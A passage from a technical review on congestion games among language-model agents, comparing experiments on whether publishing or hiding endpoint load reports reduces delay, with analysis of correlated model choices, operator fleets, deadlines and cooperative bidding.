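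These results seem to conflict with the finding by Carissimo and colleagues that a slow learner does best among fast ones. One possible reason is that agents gradually stopped exploring in the simulations by Michailidis and colleagues, so those that found a good route early could keep it. In the study by Carissimo and colleagues, agents never stopped exploring, and the continual fluctuations favoured an agent that averaged over many rounds.

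Michailidis and colleagues suggest providing live travel information to help slower learners catch up, while Carissimo and colleagues would withhold feedback about other routes to reduce the average delay. A provider that withholds similar feedback may let customers whose agents learn faster keep their advantage.

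## What language-model agents do with and without load reports

The learners described so far update their estimates by a fixed formula. A language-model agent instead picks an endpoint based on a prompt containing the rules, its own past delays and any load report. Researchers can't predict from theory how it will react, so they have put such agents into repeated congestion games and varied what the prompt contains. The results of two of these studies seem to conflict on whether agents behave better with more information or with less.

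### Two equal roads and four reports

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates 50 commuters who choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road takes 20 + 80x minutes when a share x of the commuters uses it. If they split equally, everyone takes 60 minutes. With a share p on one road, the average is 60 + 160(p − 1/2)² minutes, which approaches 100 when nearly everyone picks the same road. The equal split is both the equilibrium and the split with the lowest average time, so the price of anarchy is 1 and any loss comes from agents failing to spread out.

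Each commuter was a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on each of the last five days, any traffic report for that day, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. In some runs, agents got no report. In others, they got the previous day's travel times on both roads, only a tip naming the less crowded road, or the tip followed by a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so that road might become congested.

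| Report | Average travel time (minutes) | Share choosing yesterday's emptier road | Share changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |

Agents without a report did worst because they switched roads almost in unison. In one run, a random start put 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other. The next day the numbers were reversed. All 29 agents on the slower road then left it, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 of the 50 ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly the whole population changed roads every day and met the same congestion on the other road.

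These agents had no public report, but they could work out the load from their own travel times. The two roads' times always add up to 120 minutes, so an agent whose trip took 70 minutes could infer that the other road took 50. Publishing yesterday's times therefore gave agents only information they could already calculate, but it still changed how they reacted to that information.

The warning instead kept about 96 per cent of the agents on the same crowded road day after day, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by being the only one to switch. This is far from an equilibrium, yet the pattern persisted in all ten populations when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to day 100. They coded the agents' stated reasons in one run, and 89 per cent mentioned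 other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons are weak evidence of what drove the choices, because the agents had to state their route before giving a reason.

Agents responded more to the current report than to past experience. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's times on day 31, at least 96 per cent of agents chose the road that had been nearly empty. That day was as slow as the ones before, but the average travel time for days 36 to 50 fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. Replacing yesterday's times with the tip and warning raised the average from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96. If each agent had flipped a coin to choose a road, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, less than with any of the four reports.

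### Bias and variation

The extra time can come from a constant lean towards one road or from a response that changes from day to day. Let f be the share of agents that choose the road that was emptier the day before. The average time above 60 minutes is then exactly

160 × [(average f − 1/2)² + variance of f].

Without a report, the lean accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 extra minutes. The crowd switched roads every day, but its response hardly varied, because about 96 per cent of agents always chose the road that had been emptier the day before. With the warning, agents leaned just as strongly the other way, which again added about 34 minutes. When agents saw yesterday's times, the lean added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. The bare tip almost removed the lean, but variation still added about 4 minutes.

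A lean toward one option is easier to correct, because opposite leans cancel out. Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to some agents and the previous day's times to the rest. With 20 agents, the average time was 71 minutes when none received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 when ten did, 80 when fifteen did and 95 when all did. With 50 agents, the average was lowest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 received the warning.

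The two groups' separate responses predict this minimum fairly well. Agents with yesterday's times choose the emptier road 69.5 per cent of the time and warned agents 3.8 per cent, so warning 30 per cent of the population should bring the average to one half. But the prediction for 12 warned agents, 60.2 minutes, was about 3 minutes too low because it ignores variation and assumes that mixing the groups changes neither group's behaviour. The private signals discussed earlier work because agents respond to them in their own interest. Warning some of the agents relies instead on the measured behaviour of a single model, so a provider would have to repeat the measurements for every new model.

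It would also have to test the exact wording. Two other phrasings of yesterday's times gave averages of 75 and 79 minutes instead of 71. One rewording of the warning left the average at about 95 minutes, while another lowered it to 83. Adding yesterday's times to the bare tip raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, but adding them to the tip and warning lowered it from 95 to 86.

### Populations that did better without a report

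For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues simulated a simple learning rule on the same roads. Each agent keeps an estimate of the travel time on each road. After a trip, it moves the estimate for the road it used 30 per cent of the way towards the trip's actual time. If there is a report, it then moves both estimates halfway towards the reported times. It chooses a road at random but favours the one with the lower estimate, which it picks with a probability of about 73 per cent when the estimates differ by 10 minutes.

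These learners did much worse when they received a report of yesterday's times. Their imbalance, the average distance of a road's share from one half, rose from 0.06 without the report to 0.44 with it, and their average travel time rose from 61 to 91 minutes.

The learning rule's own numbers explain why. Suppose agents on average believe that road A takes d minutes longer than road B, where d is small. The share on A is then about 0.025d below one half. Shifting 1 per cent of the traffic changes the difference between the roads by 1.6 minutes, so A turns out to be about 4d minutes *quicker* than B. Without a report, each agent corrects only the estimate for the road it used, and the average difference shrinks to

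0.85d − 0.15 × 4d = 0.25d.

With a report, agents also move both estimates halfway to the reported times, so the difference becomes

0.5 × 0.25d − 0.5 × 4d ≈ −1.9d.

Each day the error in the learners' beliefs changes sign and nearly doubles, until the crowd swings from road to road. The same overreaction makes multiplicative weights cycle at high learning rates. By the same arithmetic, the learners would settle if they moved their beliefs less than about 29 per cent of the way towards the reported times each day.

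Ezaki and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models did better without a report too, averaging 73 minutes compared with 83 when they saw yesterday's times. These averages pool only two runs of each model, so they are much less certain than those from the ten runs with GPT-5.4-mini.

If yesterday's times count as full information, the value of ignorance is as follows.

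| Population | No report (minutes) | Yesterday's times (minutes) | Value of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.4 | 71.5 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 83.1 | 1.13 |
| Simple learners | 61.0 | 90.7 | 1.49 |

In equilibrium, all three values would be close to 1. The roads and the number of drivers never change, so reports shouldn't alter the equilibrium. The earlier rule that the value of ignorance can't exceed the price of anarchy applies only to agents in equilibrium, so the value of 1.49 doesn't contradict it. In this game, hiding load helps agents that overreact to reports, unless they overreact even more to their own experience, in which case it harms them.

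### Other models and reasoning

The tip and the warning also had different effects on different models. The table gives average travel times over five runs each.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning effort | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning effort | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning effort (its default) | 92 | 90 |
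| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |

Reasoning removed most of the harm that the warning did to GPT-5.4-mini, but it had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. At its default setting, Luna's agents stayed on one crowded road in all ten runs, even when they received only the tip. In the tip run that Ezaki and colleagues coded, Luna's agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding when explaining 88 per cent of their decisions, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. Luna's agents apparently worked out the warning's forecast for themselves and all reached the same conclusion. Ezaki and colleagues did not test the reasoning settings without a report or with yesterday's times, so these results don't show whether hiding load would help agents that reason.

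The warning increased the time lost to the lean by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 minutes for Gemini, and reduced the time lost to variation by 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. Both models moved in the same direction as GPT-5.4-mini, but their totals rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes because the two changes partly offset each other.

Copies of one model can make the same choice even when they have no history to react to. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games, telling each player only that the others run the same model. In two-player games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored close to the worst possible because both copies picked the same action. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. In congestion games between small teams with two options, most of the open-weight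 models fell below the benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two hosted models in the team games because of the cost. Gemini's poor results with 50 drivers suggest that models that choose different actions in pairs may not spread out well in large groups.

A provider could also try telling agents who their competitors are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that telling language models the other player was a copy of themselves made them only slightly better at choosing differently from it.

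### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online, who played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and six saw the tip and warning. Each person had the same five-day history as the agents and earned a bonus for short travel times.

Every group stayed close to an even split. The average time was 62.0 minutes with yesterday's times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, almost exactly what a group of 20 would average if each member chose by coin flip. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

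People did use the reports, but in different ways. When asked how they usually responded to yesterday's times, 35 of 118 people said they took the road that looked faster, and 62 said they took the other one because they expected others to switch. A person who followed the reports in the first half of the game tended to follow them in the second. On average, people chose yesterday's emptier road 51 per cent of the time with either report. The agents had hardly any individual habits. Under the warning, 98 of 100 chose yesterday's emptier road on fewer than one day in ten.

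Agents and people also reacted differently to slow and fast days. Under the warning, agents changed roads after 3 per cent of slow days and 100 per cent of fast ones, so the rare agent that found the empty road returned to the crowded one the next day. People changed roads after 47 per cent of slow days and 43 per cent of fast ones.

The comparison is imperfect because people were not told to anticipate others' reactions. Every human group also received a load report, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding load would affect people. The effect might be small, since people in Gisches and Rapoport's earlier study reached the same equilibrium whether or not they saw everyone's choices.

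### Agents and people on the same roads

Another 240 people then played in 24 groups of 20 players, with 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4-mini agents in each group. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | People's average time | Agents' average time | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
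| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |

The agents avoided the emptier road almost completely, while people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, people chose it 62 per cent of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95 per cent in the last ten rounds, so they could do little more to balance the roads. If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 3/4 = 80 minutes and the people need 20 + 80 × 1/4 = 40. An agent that switched alone would cut its time from 80 to 44 minutes.

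People did this without knowing how many agents they faced. In groups where a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed 63 per cent on average. Their choices fit simple learning from travel times, because they switched after 73 per cent of slow days but only 22 per cent of fast ones.

Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups. The planned statistical test gives p = 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some sets included people from the same recruitment sessions, and combining those sets into single units raises p to 0.06 or 0.25, the lowest values possible with so few units. The calculation for five people and 15 agents depends much less on this test because it follows from the agents' nearly unanimous choice.

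The average delay drops from 96 minutes with agents alone to 71 when the group includes five people, but almost all of the remaining delay falls on the agents. A provider that monitored only the group average would miss this. At real endpoints, customers whose agents run on a common model might likewise bear most of the delay, while customers with different software use the capacity those agents avoid.

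### Hiding what other agents chose

Goodyear and colleagues studied GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in groups of 18 agents over 40 rounds. The agents played on the Braess network described at the start, where a free bridge raises the equilibrium cost from 300 to 360, and on the same network without the bridge. Some agents saw only their own past choices, and others saw how many agents had taken each route. Agents also saw either their payoffs or their regret, which is how much they would have gained by taking the best route. They had either a full transcript of the earlier rounds, including their own reasoning, or a short summary of the results.

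Agents that saw only their own choices changed routes less often in both games. On the Braess network, this brought them closer to the inefficient equilibrium, in which all 18 agents use the bridge.

| What the prompt contains | Agents on the bridge, others' choices shown | Agents on the bridge, others' choices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with payoffs | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Summary with regret | 17.4 | 17.7 |
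| Transcript with payoffs | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Transcript with regret | 9.9 | 17.5 |

When agents received summaries and payoffs, hiding others' choices raised the cost per agent by about 9 per cent, from about 315 to 343, as estimated from the average number of agents on each route. On this network, the agents did better as a group when they strayed from equilibrium, although Goodyear and colleagues judge play by how close it is to equilibrium.

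Regret is also load information, because it shows how much better another route would have been. In every row, showing regret instead of payoffs put more agents on the bridge, while showing others' choices put fewer there. So disclosing load moved the agents towards the inefficient equilibrium or away from it, depending on which figures the prompt included. Goodyear and colleagues looked at the reasoning of one agent per condition. The agent shown summarised payoffs and everyone's choices noted the risk that others would crowd the bridge and considered quieter routes. The agent shown only its own summarised payoffs looked for a route with a consistent record.

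In Carissimo and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, feedback about all routes brought simple learners closer to the inefficient equilibrium. Those learners compared average travel times and did not predict what others would do next. When Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning rules in their own game, the amount of feedback made little difference. An average of 13.8 agents took the bridge under EXP3, which uses only an agent's own payoff, and 13.9 did under multiplicative weights, which uses the payoff of every route. Among Rapoport's human players, the average was 14.8.

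Without the bridge, an even split of nine agents per route is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the average cost falls when the split varies less from round to round. With summarised payoffs, the number of agents on a route typically varied by 3.5 when agents could see others' choices and by 2.3 when they could not. If these figures are standard deviations across rounds, the average cost was about 314 with choices visible and 306 with choices hidden, compared with 300 for an even split. If each agent chose its route by coin flip, the number would vary by 2.1 and the average cost would be 305.

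The form of the history mattered much more than whether agents could see others' choices. With full transcripts and payoffs, the number of agents on each route varied by about 7.3 in either case, which implies a cost of nearly 360. Goodyear and colleagues report that agents with a transcript often reacted only to the latest round. Customers control how their agents store past results, so they could prevent much of this swinging without any change in what the provider publishes.

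### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the road game, GPT-5.4-mini agents did better when they saw the previous day's travel times than when they didn't. In Goodyear and colleagues' game without the bridge, GPT-4o agents given a summary did better when they could not see others' choices. Both results come from tests with two equal routes, where the best outcome is an even split of agents between them.

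Neither study hid the load completely, because agents given less information in the prompt could have worked out the rest. In the GPT-4o game, for example, an agent with a payoff of 60 could infer that 13 agents had used its route, since that payoff means a cost of 340 and a route costs 210 plus 10 per user. The experiments therefore compare different ways of presenting the same history, and language models are sensitive to presentation.

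The prompts also encouraged different kinds of thinking. Ezaki and colleagues asked every agent to consider how others would react, even when there was no report, and GPT-5.4-mini answered without reasoning first. Goodyear and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step but did not mention others' reactions. In that study, agents that saw only their own results tended to stay with a route that had worked well for them. Agents saw five days of history in one study and all earlier rounds in the other. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

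The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o agents with full transcripts swung between routes much as GPT-5.4-mini agents did without a report, and hiding others' choices did not reduce the GPT-4o agents' swings. Claude and Gemini agents, like GPT-4o agents given a summary, did better when the prompt contained less. Across the two studies, the choice of model and prompt changed the cost of competition at least as much as whether load was shown or hidden.

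Instructing agents to keep their current choice may also prevent swings. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 language-model agents that saw only their own past travel times, like the agents without a report in the road game, but their prompts included a human-like reluctance to change habits. One road took 20 minutes plus 3 per user, and the other 40 minutes plus 1 per user.

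In a single 20-day simulation, all 40 agents chose the road with the shorter empty travel time on the first day and needed 140 minutes. After six days, 15 agents were on that road and 25 on the other. Both roads then took 65 minutes, which is the Wardrop equilibrium, and the agents stopped switching. A planner could have reduced the average only to 64.4 minutes. In a related test, in which agents chose when to leave home, removing the instruction slowed the adjustment and sometimes prevented the agents from settling.

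### Conditions that the experiments leave out

Ezaki and colleagues and Goodyear and colleagues gave agents equal roads, or a symmetric network, whose speed never changed, so hiding load could not cause the largest loss found earlier, in which uninformed agents keep using a broken endpoint. The prompts also stated how many agents were playing and how delay depends on their number, so hiding load could not produce the gain that Ashlagi and colleagues derived for cautious agents that overestimate the number of competitors. Liu and colleagues used roads with unequal capacities, but those roads were also fixed.

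Some studies do leave language-model agents uncertain about demand. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents did not know this limit or how many agents were competing. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. The agents ran on models with at most 410 million parameters, far smaller than those behind today's agents, and Johnson did not compare them with agents that knew the limit and the number of competitors. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which studies a similar game with a fixed capacity, finds that language-model agents coordinate no better than people or simple baselines.

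None of these experiments used real endpoints. On the simulated roads, all agents move at the same moment, read reports of the same age and start each day with empty roads. Agents at real endpoints send requests at different times, which should weaken herding, as varying the age of reports did in Mitzenmacher's simulations. But an overloaded endpoint carries its backlog into the next period and also receives retries. A mass switch that slows the roads for one day could therefore slow an endpoint near its capacity for much longer. When an endpoint is well below capacity, extra requests add little delay, so the road game probably exaggerates the harm.

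## Identical models, large fleets and goals other than speed

Most of the theory of hidden load assumes that agents choose independently, that each is too small to affect congestion alone, and that all want to minimise delay. AI agents can violate all three assumptions, because thousands may run on the same model, a single company may send much of the traffic, and many agents have no reason to value speed for its own sake.

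### Copies that choose alike

If 50 agents each flip a coin to choose between two endpoints, the split is rarely far from even, because independent choices largely cancel out. Correlated choices cancel less. Suppose each of N agents picks the first endpoint with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation r. The variance of that endpoint's load is the sum of N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of r·p(1 − p), which gives

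N·p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

On the two equal roads in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, the average travel time exceeds the optimum by 160 times the variance of the share of agents on either road. For 50 agents with p = 1/2, the excess is 0.8 × (1 + 49r) minutes.

| Correlation between two agents | Extra minutes, 50 agents | Extra minutes, 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
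| 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

Agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1 if a shared habit makes every agent pick the first road with a probability of 66 per cent on half of the days and 34 per cent on the others, so the agents need not behave identically. Adding more agents evens out their independent errors but not a shared habit, so in a large population nearly all the extra time comes from correlation.

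Hiding load information means that agents no longer share the same report, but they still reason alike. Suppose the report and the model's own tendencies each cause a correlation of 0.1, independently of each other. Together they add 8.6 minutes. Hiding the report reduces this to 4.7 minutes, whereas independent agents would add only 0.8. The remaining correlation can be very high, since GPT-5.4-mini agents that received no report lost about as much time as a correlation of 0.9 would cause.

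A mix of models helps more. If the 50 agents run on five unrelated models, and the ten copies of each always choose alike, the extra time is 8 minutes, compared with 40 minutes if all 50 run on one model and always choose alike.

Identical agents may need more than a label to make different choices. Sinishaw and colleagues, who ran about 53,000 games, point out that copies of a model have no outside signal or player number to break the tie when they should choose differently. Their similarity helps in games that reward making the same choice. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to pick different targets and never completed the task at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output is least random. Giving each agent a fixed public role, leader or follower, did not help. Agents did better when they tried to predict which targets the others would choose.

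A provider can break the tie with private recommendations. If it sends exactly 25 of the 50 agents to each road, the correlation between any two agents' choices is −1/49 and the number of agents on each road has zero variance, which is better than independent choice. Agents have no reason to ignore the recommendations, because both roads then take the same time.

### Experiments with overload

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a scarce resource. As in the El Farol game, an agent scored a point if it made a request when there was room or held back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds.

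When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had requested it at random with a probability of one half (capacity divided by the number of agents), the rate would have been 31 per cent. In the three-agent games, random requests by the same rule would have overloaded the resource in 26 or 30 per cent of rounds, depending on capacity.

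Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronises the agents, but this cannot fully explain the larger models' overloads, because those agents also made too many requests. Overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds and each takes at least three requests, so the agents must have averaged at least 2.2 requests per round, which exceeds the capacity of two.

Some of this eagerness is ordinary selfishness. If the other three agents each request half the time, an agent that requests has a 1/2 chance of finding room, while one that holds back has only a 1/8 chance of being right, because all three others must request. Each agent therefore gains by requesting more often. Independent agents reach equilibrium when each requests in 65 per cent of rounds, which overloads the resource 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models did slightly better than that and the larger ones clearly worse.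 Mori and Johnson caution that the two groups also differed in their personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap.

When three agents on the larger models shared a resource with room for one, they overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds if prompted to be cautious and in 89 per cent if prompted to be optimistic. Correlations within each group were low, so the difference came mainly from how often the agents made requests.

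Mori and Johnson also compared two ways to make agents less predictable. Using ordinary code to reverse 15 per cent of the final decisions kept them more varied than raising the randomness of the model's text did. When agents choose evenly between two options, independent reversals at this rate roughly halve the correlation between their decisions, so on the two roads an excess of 4.7 minutes would fall to 2.7. An operator could go further and let the model set only the probabilities, with code making a separate random draw for each agent.

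Johnson's experiment with seven agents compared populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, each agent made a request with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Others added learning, different language models, and a tendency to form groups. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned caused the most. Above that level, the populations that combined different models with learning did best. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

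The groups matter because agents that move together make demand vary more. If all seven act together, the variance of demand is proportional to 7² = 49. If they form independent groups of three, three and one, it is proportional to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and if all seven act independently, it is proportional to 7. Smaller groups mean fewer overloads when capacity is scarce, but the grouping no longer helps when there is ample capacity, because a group of three fits easily.

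Neither experiment compared hidden with visible load. The simplest population's coin flips were already set to match the capacity, so its success is not evidence that keeping agents uninformed helps. To get cooperative agents to randomise well, a provider would have to publish the ratio of capacity to agents, though selfish agents would still request more often than that ratio implies.

### One operator with many agents

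An operator can direct copies of a model as one fleet instead of letting each copy choose its own endpoint. The fleet then acts as a large player that splits its traffic among endpoints, like the players that Ashlagi and colleagues studied. To minimise its own total delay, it compares endpoints by the sum of two quantities: the endpoint's latency, and the fleet's load there multiplied by the rate at which latency rises with load.

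Suppose k equal fleets share the endpoints in Pigou's example. If the fast endpoint carries x in total and one fleet sends y of that, moving a little more there costs the fleet x + y, compared with 1 at the slow endpoint. At equilibrium these are equal and each fleet has y = x/k, so x = k/(k + 1). The total latency is

x² + 1 − x = (k² + k + 1)/(k + 1)².

| Equal fleets | Total latency in Pigou's example | Most that hiding can save | Worst price of anarchy, affine latency |
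|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.6% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 7.7% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 18% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Very many | 1 | 25% | 1.33 |

A single fleet already does what a planner would, so hiding load can only harm it. With two fleets, the possible saving is small. If the two endpoints swap speeds at random, hiding which one is fast achieves the full saving in the third column, because uninformed fleets divide their traffic equally.

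Hiding load information also helps fleets in a narrower range of cases. If the slow endpoint takes s seconds, hiding helps small agents when s is between 0.5 and 1.5, but it helps two fleets only when s is between 0.75 and 1.5. The possible harm is no smaller, because if the slow endpoint takes 100 seconds, informed fleets avoid it entirely, while uninformed fleets still send it half of their traffic.

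The last column uses a bound from *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009). For k equal fleets with the same options and affine latency, the price of anarchy is at most 4k²/((k + 1)(3k − 1)), and some games reach this bound. The paper also shows that such fleets behave as if they jointly minimised the total latency plus k − 1 times the divisible-traffic version of the potential from Rosenthal's proof. With one fleet, the second term is zero, so the fleet minimises total latency. As the number of fleets grows, the potential dominates and the outcome approaches that of small selfish agents.

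Fleets usually differ in size, but this does not raise the worst-case total delay on parallel endpoints. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) proves that with affine latency, total delay for a given number of fleets is highest when they are all the same size. It also proves that for any convex latency functions, fleets never have a higher total delay than the same traffic made up of small agents, and the price of anarchy never exceeds the number of fleets. Hiding load from two fleets can therefore at most halve their total delay, however steeply latency rises. These results cover series-parallel networks in which every fleet has the same options.

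#### A fleet among small agents

A fleet that sends some of its requests to a slower endpoint helps other agents more than itself. If one fleet accounts for half the traffic in Pigou's example and small agents account for the rest, the fleet sends half of its requests to the slow endpoint. The fast endpoint then takes 0.75 seconds. The small agents all use it, while the fleet waits 0.875 seconds on average. If every agent chose for itself, they would all wait 1 second, so the small agents save 0.25 seconds per request and the fleet saves an average of 0.125.

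Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved that this pattern holds on any parallel links where each link's latency is convex and strictly increases with load. Forming fleets reduces delay for everybody, smaller fleets have less delay than larger ones, and agents outside any fleet have the least.

A small fleet may have no effect. Suppose the slow endpoint takes 0.8 seconds, so small agents put 80 per cent of the traffic on the fast one. A fleet with a tenth of the traffic would move all of its requests to the slow endpoint, but small agents would then send more of theirs to the fast one until both endpoints again took 0.8 seconds. The fleet starts to reduce the waste only once it carries more than a fifth of the traffic. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three parallel roads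 in which this threshold is about 25 per cent. It also proves that on parallel roads, under certain assumptions, a larger fleet never raises the price of anarchy.

#### When a fleet adds to the waste

Fleets can make delays worse if agents have access to different endpoints, perhaps because their owners configured them differently. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, a group of small agents and a fleet each have one unit of traffic. Both can use a shared endpoint that takes x seconds. The small agents also have a reserve endpoint that takes 1.9 seconds, and the fleet has one that takes 2.8.

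If the fleet's agents chose for themselves, they would all use the shared endpoint and wait 1.9 seconds. The small agents would send a tenth of their traffic to their reserve, and the total would be 3.80. The fleet instead moves a tenth of its own traffic to its slower reserve to relieve the shared endpoint. The small agents fill the gap, so the shared endpoint still takes 1.9 seconds, and the fleet's average wait rises to 1.99. The total is 3.89, compared with 2.90 under a planner, so the price of anarchy is 1.34, slightly above the limit of 4/3 for small agents. With affine latency, the limit is 3/2 for any network and any number of fleets.

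These results also hold only if the operator minimises its fleet's total delay. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) studies a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator instead tries to attract as many drivers as possible. It finds that the operator can often win all of them by copying the routes they would have chosen themselves. Such a fleet would carry all the traffic without removing any of the waste. Other strategies with the same aim made traffic unpredictable from day to day.

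An operator with many customers has a related problem, because those it sends to the slow endpoint may leave. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, start from this constraint in Pigou's network and design a mechanism that leads several competing planners to the optimal division of traffic. They argue that this result requires competition.

### Deadlines and token budgets

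An agent with a deadline does not benefit from a lower average delay if its own answer arrives too late. In a simple example, one endpoint takes x seconds when a share x of the agents use it, the other always takes 1.2 seconds, and which is which changes at random. Informed agents all use the faster endpoint and wait 1 second. Uninformed agents divide equally, so half wait 0.5 seconds and half wait 1.2, for an average of 0.85. Hiding the information lowers the average by 15 per cent, but if every task has a deadline of 1 second, it also makes half the agents miss a deadline that all of them would otherwise have met.

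With a deadline of 0.9 seconds, the comparison can reverse. Informed agents may all crowd onto the fast endpoint and miss the deadline, and none can gain by moving to the slow one. If the provider hides which endpoint is fast, half the agents succeed. With a deadline of 2 seconds, all agents succeed under either policy, so the time that hiding saves doesn't benefit them.

An agent willing to use extra tokens can undermine the hiding of load information by sending the same request to both endpoints and using whichever reply comes first. In Pigou's example with endpoints that swap, uninformed agents wait 0.75 seconds on average, while a single agent that duplicates its requests always gets an answer in half a second. But if every agent does this, all the traffic reaches the fast endpoint, everyone waits 1 second again, and the agents use twice as many tokens. A token budget prevents duplication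 if an agent values the tokens for a second request more than the quarter of a second it would save.

Duplicate requests also limit the harm from hiding that an endpoint is broken. When one endpoint answers in 1 second and the other takes 100, an uninformed agent that sends its request to both waits only 1 second.

Delay does not matter to some agents, such as those that work overnight on a fixed budget. A load report would not change where they send requests, but a lower price might. If half of the traffic in Pigou's example goes to the slow endpoint because it is cheaper, the other half can use the fast one and wait half a second. This is the planner's outcome, reached without hiding anything. If the endpoints swap roles, the discount has to move to the one that is now slow, and every agent can then tell from the discount which endpoint is fast.

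### Agents that cooperate

Language-model agents may also hold back for one another's benefit. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents that ran on Google's Gemini Pro and could not communicate. In the first game, a market for shared capacity, each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total amount bid.

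When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents played the selfish equilibrium. In the two-agent version, where the whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent, this means each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 0.5. Under another prompt, the agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome. If both bid 0.1, for example, each still gets half the capacity but makes a profit of 0.9.

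The agents cooperated because the second prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. The cooperation did not reduce any waste of capacity, since both agents valued the capacity equally and received the same shares as before. Their gain came entirely from the provider, whose income fell from 1 to 0.2.

The second game is closer to congestion. Each agent chooses a quantity, and for each unit it gains 15 and loses an amount equal to the total quantity. An endpoint whose latency equals its load would have the same effect on agents that decide how many requests to send. Two agents that could see each other's choices began at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each. By the fifth round, both had reduced their quantities to 3.75, the best joint choice. This cut the total by a quarter and raised each agent's net benefit from 25 to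 28.1.

The restraint depended on future rounds. In a ten-round game, one agent increased its quantity in round nine, and in the last round an agent made the choice that was best for itself alone. An agent that will shut down when its task ends is always close to its last round. Yao and colleagues also found that agents told nothing about the number of rounds behaved unstably, somewhere between short-term and long-term play.

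Larger groups cooperated when each agent could see the others' individual choices, but not when agents saw only the total. Agents that saw only the total acted somewhat erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness, which they cannot judge from a total.

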